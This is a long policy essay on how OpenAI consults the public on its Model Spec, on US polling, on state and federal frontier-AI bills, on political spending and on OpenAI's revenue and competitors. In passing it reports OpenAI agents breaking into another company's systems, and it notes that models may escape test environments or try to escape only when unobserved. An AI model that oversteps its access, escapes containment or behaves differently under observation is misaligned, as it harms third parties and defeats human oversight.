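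The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. Someone ranking answers to a single request has little reason to think about what happens when a campaign makes the same request ten million times. OpenAI pointed out that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Participants might have changed their minds after hearing the argument, but OpenAI didn't ask them. It also didn't check whether they supported the changes it had drawn from their answers.

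Public input also has less effect on the Model Spec's most important rules. The spec contains hard rules, which users cannot override, and defaults such as tone, which they can. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a proposed change the higher the rule ranked in this hierarchy.

### Asking why people disagree

OpenAI returned to the survey in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents 986 requests with about 15,000 criteria for judging the answers. The company wrote some of the criteria beforehand, and participants wrote others. People rated each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid it) to +10 (the model should do it).

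The criteria often conflicted. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues kept all the criteria in a full version and made a shorter one with up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request. They warned that the shorter version often reflected the biases of the group's dominant views.

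Any method of adding up such ratings gives some people more influence than others. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at +8 on average counts for 8 × 2 = 16. If a participant writes a criterion and rates it +8, it counts for only 8, because nobody else saw it. A concern that only one participant raised therefore gets less weight, even if everyone would have agreed with it.

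The researchers then tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Given two new answers, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three quarters of comparisons. They predict a group's preferences better than an individual's, and a single set of rules for everyone will have the same weakness.

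Hitzig and colleagues presented CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and announced no changes to the Model Spec. But OpenAI made the data public, so critics can measure how far its models depart from what the participants wanted. Publishing the data doesn't oblige the company to respond to what critics find.

### Who approves the rules

OpenAI described its procedure two months later in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone who works there can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs, along with internal testing, new products and changes in safety policy. The company says many changes have come from outside criticism.

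Publishing the Spec helps people hold OpenAI to account even if they can't vote on it. When ChatGPT behaves oddly, they can check whether it is breaking the published rules or following a rule they dislike. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models with the Spec. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, usually up to three months ahead, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet follow it fully, so persuading the company to change the text does not guarantee that the models will change.

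### The April 2026 blueprint

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on preparing for superintelligence (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). The paper's 20 proposals, listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, cover the gains from AI and the public's part in decisions.

To spread the gains, OpenAI wants governments to tax capital and AI-driven profits more as income from work shrinks. It also suggests a "right to AI" that makes access affordable everywhere, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and support that expands automatically when disruption passes a set level. Employers would share productivity gains through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. A Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI companies and businesses that use AI.

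To widen participation, OpenAI proposes giving workers formal input into how their employers use AI, and the public representative ways to help decide how AI systems should behave. Other proposals include audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting accidents and limits on how governments use AI. According to *Open AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, OpenAI wants non-governmental institutions to try out new approaches and governments to expand the ones that work.

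None of the 20 proposals binds OpenAI. The company said it would collect feedback by email, fund related research with grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits, and hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI was reviewing potential grant recipients but did not mention any change to the proposals in its update.

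OpenAI can't create a national tax or a welfare programme, but it can let the public help write the Model Spec without anyone's permission. Its blueprint called for public input so that "engineers or executives behind closed doors" don't define alignment alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, replied that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow". That overlooks the surveys OpenAI had already run, but OpenAI had not promised to follow the result of a public process, or even to publish its reasons whenever it did not. Salvaggio is right on that point, because OpenAI could make either promise without a government.

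The Public Wealth Fund is the most ambitious and the vaguest proposal for sharing the gains. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, notes that OpenAI did not specify how to pay for it, but cites Altman's suggestion elsewhere that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* objects that OpenAI frames the fund as a voluntary collaboration between policymakers and companies.

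At OpenAI's valuation of about $800 billion that April, the first payment would have been worth $20 billion, or about $60 for each person in the United States. If the fund kept its shares and the company issued enough new ones each year to give it another 2.5% of the enlarged total, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). A shareholder of that size could put serious pressure on management if its shares carried ordinary voting rights; otherwise, citizens would receive money but have no say in what the company did.

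In the passages Gardels quotes, OpenAI discusses paying the fund's returns to citizens but doesn't discuss letting them vote its shares. A fund that only paid dividends would be open to the objection Altman made four months later in his "dear peasants" impression. At the April event, he preferred giving people computing power to paying them a monthly stipend. He argued that people know what they need and are creative about how they use things. They would still have to use that computing power on terms set by whoever ran the computers and the models.

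In the blueprint, OpenAI also accepted some of the restrictions Altman later attacked. It wrote that some systems "may need to be controlled for safety" and that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. Instead, it said, people would need AI that was useful, affordable and private. This position is reasonable and quite close to the case for restricted release.

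### Why consult at all?

Consultation has practical advantages over handing the decision to the public. OpenAI revises the Model Spec as new products appear, and a legislature or a worldwide vote would struggle to keep up. OpenAI's staff can also see patterns of misuse that members of the public cannot. No election includes all of the company's users, who live in most countries, but OpenAI can at least survey people in Kenya and Chile about a product that American law might otherwise shape without them.

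Binding votes could also endanger minorities. In one CoVal request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The participants' most popular criteria included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A sample drawn in proportion to the world's population might well have demanded the opposite. Anyone who wants the public to control a model's values has to decide which people to include and what a majority can't change.

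The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* opposes public input on different grounds, arguing that it would turn innovation into a collective project whose purposes society dictates to entrepreneurs. Competition between models with different values would suit customers, but not a job applicant whose application is read by a model the employer chose.

The main objection to consultation is that it can make a company's power look legitimate without reducing it. OpenAI wrote that increasing legitimacy was a key goal of the survey, and worried that people might not trust a process with so many automated parts. The lack of any obligation to act on the results is a bigger problem, because an executive can cite 80% agreement as public support and leave the remaining disagreements to internal review. OpenAI reduced this risk by publishing the data and the requests it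 turned down, but the 1,000 people who ranked answers did not authorise it to decide for a billion users.

### Arrangements a company has to obey

Zoë Hitzig, the first author of *CoVal*, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, partly over advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she asked for "a binding structure with independent oversight" over users' personal data instead of a blog post of principles. She proposed a board of independent experts and users' representatives that would decide which conversations companies may use for targeted advertising and what companies must tell users.

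Her warning example was Facebook, which once let users vote on changes to its policies and then abolished the votes. A vote was binding only if 30% of active users took part, which meant roughly 300 million people by the last vote in December 2012. About 670,000 voted, and about 88% of them opposed Facebook's plans, which included ending the votes. Facebook went ahead because turnout was too low to bind it. The threshold was so high that the votes were in practice only a form of consultation.

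Hitzig's other precedents give outsiders more power. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it may reject the board's wider policy recommendations. German law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, though in most of these companies a chair chosen by the shareholders' side can break a tie. At MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, members decide case by case whether researchers may use their records and govern the cooperative's policies at a general assembly.

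| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can the company ignore them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 grants | Ten teams and the people they consulted | Yes |
| Blueprint inbox, 2026 | More than 400 respondents | Yes |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Yes, though OpenAI published some of its reasons |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Yes, though it trained a research model on their principles |
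| Facebook's user votes, until 2012 | All users | Yes, unless 30% of them vote |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts | Only on general policy |
| German supervisory boards | Workers' representatives | No, but shareholders can usually outvote them |
| MIDATA | Members | No |

*"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other (through better data flow)*, a newsletter article that welcomed the blueprint, suggests letting people use the data they contribute to AI as votes for particular values. This could give users some leverage if they could withhold data from a company that ignored them. But it would favour people who produce a lot of useful data, and people who never use AI would have no vote on systems that still affect them.

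Hitzig's board would fit the Model Spec better, because a small group with access to OpenAI's evidence could study a hard rule for weeks before deciding. OpenAI could begin with a few topics, such as political persuasion, and keep emergency safety decisions for itself. It would have to let somebody else choose the members and agree not to dismiss them over rulings it disliked. A company that can abolish the board at any time can still ignore it, as happened to Facebook's users.

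## Public control through votes and laws

Elections and legislation are the usual way for the public to control a powerful industry. They work whether or not the industry agrees, whereas OpenAI could dissolve a board that it had set up itself. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. In the United States, where OpenAI is based, most people tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI, even if that slows its development. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

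### What Americans tell pollsters

| Pollster and date of survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
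| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% concerned, 10% excited, 38% both equally |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe |
| NBC News, early 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits? | 57% yes, 34% no |
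| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | About 1,400 US adults | Would you support an AI data centre in your community? | 65% opposed |

Gallup's question is the most useful on pace because people had to choose between safety rules and speed. Its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had little reason to seek support for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and its 64% combines people who want to wait with those who want to stop for good, but its result is consistent with Gallup's. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentioned a new poll by the writers' publication, Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

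These answers are less useful to lawmakers. A person who wants more regulation may be thinking of fake videos, lost jobs or children's chatbots, and may never have heard of the catastrophic risks that worry Amodei. Gallup's question also mentioned slower development as the only drawback of safety rules. Support might have been lower if it had mentioned China or more expensive services.

Most of OpenAI's users can't vote in American elections. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, well below the American figure.

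### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

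These votes had consequences. AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, so a town that refuses a building permit can slow them down in a way that a survey on the Model Spec cannot. This is direct public control, although a company that loses in one county can often build in another.

The votes are weaker evidence of what people think about AI. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and might have opposed a smelter for the same reasons. A data centre burdens its neighbours, while people all over the world use the models it runs. Someone who likes ChatGPT and uses it every day can therefore sensibly vote against a data centre nearby. The measures also reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organised, so the results probably overstate hostility in the country as a whole.

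Still, dislike of AI may have made it easier to say no. A town that expected to gain a lot from AI might have accepted higher electricity bills, but the polls suggest that few Americans expect to gain that much. The votes on 3 November were not about whether OpenAI should train a more capable model or who should test it.

### Altman's licence proposal

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. He also called for audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers.

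Later that month he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote an essay on superintelligence. They wanted the public to set limits on such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They also wanted the rules to apply only to the most powerful systems, and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

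OpenAI was less supportive of the European Union's AI Act, which was about to pass. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the law's "high-risk" category. Altman had suggested in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

By May 2025 Altman had turned against licensing, the central part of his own proposal. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful models. He still said he wanted regulation, but a light federal version that would not slow the industry down. In the meantime, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden and cancelled Biden's order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could compete with American models.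 Those changes are reasons to worry more about speed, but they don't reduce the danger from unsafe models, which the licence was meant to address.

### State laws and the fight to override them

Congress did little to regulate AI, and the states acted first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

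In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In return, companies would work with the federal government voluntarily. The proposal would have removed binding state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones, though a company can reasonably object to following different rules in each of fifty states. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

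OpenAI has been friendlier to milder state laws. When California tried again with SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. That December, both companies expressed support for New York's similar RAISE Act and also called for a federal law.

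OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in 2026, this time over an Illinois bill. WIRED reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill, which would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters, including mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute. California's law mostly lets a developer write its own safety plan and then penalises it for breaking the plan. Outsiders can therefore enforce the plan, but the company still decides how much safety to promise.

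### Political money

OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that he helped launch in August 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund supports a single national AI policy and opposes politicians who favour stricter state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

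Brockman says he gives this money as a private citizen. Altman's best-known political gift of the period, $1 million for Trump's inauguration in January 2025, was also personal and much smaller. But a legislator considering a tough AI bill will hardly care whether a person or a company paid for the attack advertisements. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

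This spending doesn't fit easily with Altman's wish for people to control the future. Voters can overrule OpenAI only if they can elect legislators who disagree with it, and a fund with more than $100 million makes that harder. But everyone in American politics may spend money on elections, and Anthropic's $20 million could also buy influence over the rules for its competitors. Hashim and colleagues at Transformer expect AI money in the 2028 election to "dwarf" what the companies and their allies spent on the 2026 midterms.

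### The September welcome

On 14 September 2026 Altman wrote on X that he would be glad to see a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" for frontier models, but OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it began to slow down. Amodei had asked for the exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. The Next Web reported that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system will be safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

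Acting early is sensible if a danger is close, but it also means that OpenAI decides what counts as a good safety case until a law sets a different standard. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's June policy paper had already gone further than the government on safety, or at least in a different direction.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump around the start of October. The White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

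OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, gives protecting human control as a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But such an agreement would be a promise between competitors, and people outside the labs could not vote on it or enforce it.

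### Does Altman oppose regulation?

Altman has supported government regulation, contrary to some press reports on the Senra interview that presented him as an opponent. He asked for regulation in 2023, called for it urgently in Delhi in February 2026, and welcomed a federal framework three weeks after the interview.

It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that OpenAI has fought or tried to soften several of the binding laws that came close to passing, including Europe's AI Act and SB 1047. In 2025 Altman rejected government approval of new models, which he had earlier proposed, and OpenAI asked to be exempt from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation. He prefers federal rules to state ones and has been most supportive of rules that nobody has written yet. His support for New York's law is an exception, though that law requires much less of OpenAI than a licence would.

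Altman may have changed his mind again. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and he was talking about limits on progress that he would probably have called disastrous a year earlier. His response to the bills now before Congress will be better evidence of his views than another statement of principle.

### Three federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After complaints, they narrowed the override to catastrophic risks and introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge dropped its objections,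 Trahan's office said.

The July version would require larger developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

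OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in April, or $68 million a day, so one violation would cost it up to 15% of a day's revenue. That would hurt, but a company sure it was about to win a race to superintelligence might decide to pay, so the threat of prosecution matters more.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the emergency power covers only catastrophic risks, on the scale of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or about a billion dollars in damage. A lab would have to report each time a model escaped from its test environment, but the government could step in only if it saw a danger on that scale. The commentary also points out that a lab can reduce its number of reports by training a model not to escape, or by accidentally training it to try only when nobody is watching.

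Most criticism of the July bill came from people who wanted a stronger one. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September, ARI joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many others in a letter asking the Senate for safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI et al., 2026).

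Two stronger proposals followed, and Trahan revised her own. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

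The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and his co-authors consider it the strongest of the three. The table draws on their comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
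|---|---|---|---|
| Does every advanced model need approval? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can states have stricter laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors' parties | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

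The SAFE draft would cover decisions that the other forms of public control do not. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its most dangerous system in-house. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim against OpenAI under that rule.

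The three bills also differ in what happens when the regulator doesn't make a decision. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a company could release a model unless the Secretary found a good enough reason to stop it. Under MONITOR, the company would have to wait for approval. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under FRONTIER and delay safe ones under MONITOR.

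All three would give considerable power to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A president could press the department to block the models of a company he disliked, or to approve those of a friend's company. Altman's warning about concentrated power applies here as much as it does to Anthropic. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this problem fairly well, because any federal official could restrict a model as an imminent catastrophe only through the act's hearings and courts. As well as protecting the public from AI companies, this would protect the companies from the White House.

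### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In its September and November statements, as quoted, OpenAI supports a federal framework and shared standards but doesn't back any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act is closest to what the company has asked for, especially in its July form, which set one national standard for catastrophic risks. MONITOR closely resembles the licence Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE draft would write into law the kind of limit on capabilities that he and Brockman want labs to agree on. If Altman means what he wrote on 30 November, he has less reason to object to the draft than he would have had a year ago.

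Anthropic's position is less clear. In June Amodei wanted governments to be able to block a model that failed safety tests, which is close to MONITOR and SAFE. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill could even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today, and worried that passing it would prevent tougher rules later. A stronger bipartisan bill was already before Congress while Anthropic was circulating its draft, which casts doubt on the explanation that Anthropic offered a weak bill because it thought nothing stronger could pass.

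None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends at the start of January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed. If the SAFE draft became law, the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the 15 months OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2.

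### Did anyone consent?

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks AI companies have already bypassed democracy. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in September, Torres (2026) accused them of professing respect for democracy while "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people."

Altman made a similar complaint in a 2016 New Yorker profile. He said that if he weren't involved in OpenAI, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). He also said that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board. OpenAI never held such an election.

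The usual reply is that people consent by using the products. More than a billion people have chosen ChatGPT, most of them without being forced to, and they can stop at any time. OpenAI has also long treated early release as a way for the public to find a system's flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts. This gives people a real chance to object, unlike a secret project that suddenly announced superintelligence.

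But using a product is consent to very little. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has accepted today's ChatGPT, but hasn't agreed that OpenAI should train a system much smarter than people. People who never use it haven't agreed to anything, yet an accident would affect them too. David Hume made the same objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

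The polls are also evidence against treating use of AI as approval of it. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 62% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while half were more concerned than excited about it. Many people evidently use AI and also want stricter rules for it.

But Torres's demand is hard to meet in full. No technology has ever had the consent of everyone it affected, and requiring it would have stopped the railways. A more practical standard is that people can make binding decisions through their representatives before the harm is done. The industry does not meet that standard for superintelligence, because no federal law yet lets anyone outside the companies decide whether to build it. Congress is partly to blame, as it has had Altman's licence proposal since 2023.

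One danger of passing a law quickly is that it could favor large companies. Duncan (2026) argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of it. A large company can pay for lawyers and auditors and wait months for approval, while a new competitor may not survive this. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect in 2018. Websites dropped small suppliers more often than Google and Facebook, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

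The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this by covering only the companies that spend the most on AI research. Representative Scott Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the Act would cover a "handful of companies" and that startups could keep building. That protects a small company until it becomes big enough to threaten OpenAI, when it would face the same costs with less money. A licence like MONITOR's would be the biggest obstacle for such a challenger, especially one that published its weights.

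Congress could limit the damage from a hasty mistake by making the law expire after a few years unless renewed. This protection is weaker than it looks, because Congress can later make the law permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set many of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but then made most of them permanent.

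## How the position fits OpenAI's market position

Both strict laws and the freedom from restrictions that Altman defends can favour the companies that already lead the AI industry. OpenAI has more users than any other AI developer, so it would do well in a future where nearly everyone uses AI and few rules limit what companies release. Altman therefore has a commercial reason to say what he told Senra, whether or not he believes it.

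### OpenAI's business

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion when the interview came out, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Annualised revenue projects a recent month's or quarter's sales over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company has earned. In September OpenAI counted 1.2 billion people using its products each week.

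OpenAI's sales grew quickly over the summer and then stalled. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a rise of nearly 50% for the quarter and attributes it to newer models and products for businesses. By early October, annualised revenue was about $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

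Several outlets had reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods are legal, but the difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

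OpenAI depends less on consumers than it used to. It said in March that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue. In the third quarter, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, its business revenue more than doubled while its total annualised revenue grew by a little over 70%. If businesses supplied 40% at the start of the quarter, they supplied about 47% by the end (0.4 × 2 ÷ 1.7). Consumer sales also grew, adding more revenue in those three months than in all of 2025.

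In July, Constantin (2026) described ChatGPT as "quietly filling with ads" in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Advertising lets OpenAI make money from people who will never subscribe, so a free user is worth more to the company than before.

OpenAI needs revenue to pay for computing. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, not counting salaries, which is more than the $10 billion OpenAI took in from July to September. Its longer-term deals are much larger. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, the interviewer put them at about a trillion dollars and asked who would pay. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," Altman said.

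### The competition

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI from far fewer people. In a March 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, and a securities filing in November put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. About 45% of its revenue comes from its API (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Its customers are largely businesses and programmers who use a lot of AI and pay for all of it. Anthropic's September prospectus also listed $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, as Mills reported, and the total disclosed in November was higher.

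Google has the most users after OpenAI. Its Gemini app had passed 750 million monthly users early in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Google's parent company said in October that the app had passed 1 billion. OpenAI's 1.2 billion is a weekly count, so its lead is larger than the difference between the two figures. But Google can fund Gemini with profits from search advertising, while OpenAI has no older business to support it.

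The makers of open-weight models earn little compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. Most big Chinese developers publish their weights, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Revenue understates how much people use these models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy pays the developer nothing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Open-weight makers |
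|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults using its chatbot in a week, March 2026 | 31% | 3% | 21% | DeepSeek: 1% |
| Share of visits to chatbot websites, mid-2026 | 54% | Nearly 8% | 27% | DeepSeek: 4% |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (November) | $65 billion (July) | No separate figure | Six Chinese firms: a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total |
| Computing capacity used, December 2025, in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.58 million | No comparable estimate |

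The website shares come from the traffic analysis firm Similarweb, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. OpenAI is losing share even in web traffic, where it leads, though total traffic to AI sites grew so much that ChatGPT probably still gained visits.

### How the message helps OpenAI

Altman wants to counter concentrated power by giving everyone AI, and OpenAI is the company best placed to do that. If a government gave every citizen an allowance to spend on AI, many would spend it on ChatGPT because they already use it. Altman also told Stratechery that "most people will want to have one AI service", and described one that would have knowledge of its users and be available to them in other companies' apps. Users would find such a service hard to leave once it held years of their history.

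Opposing restrictions protects OpenAI's releases. Its revenue rose by roughly $3 billion from the second quarter to the third, helped by newer models, and a rule that delayed those models would have reduced that increase. The clearest example is Astra, which OpenAI sold to the public despite its "Critical" cybersecurity rating. If the industry had agreed to give such models only to vetted users, as Anthropic first did with Mythos, OpenAI would still have had to pay for the computers but could not have sold its best product to most of its customers.

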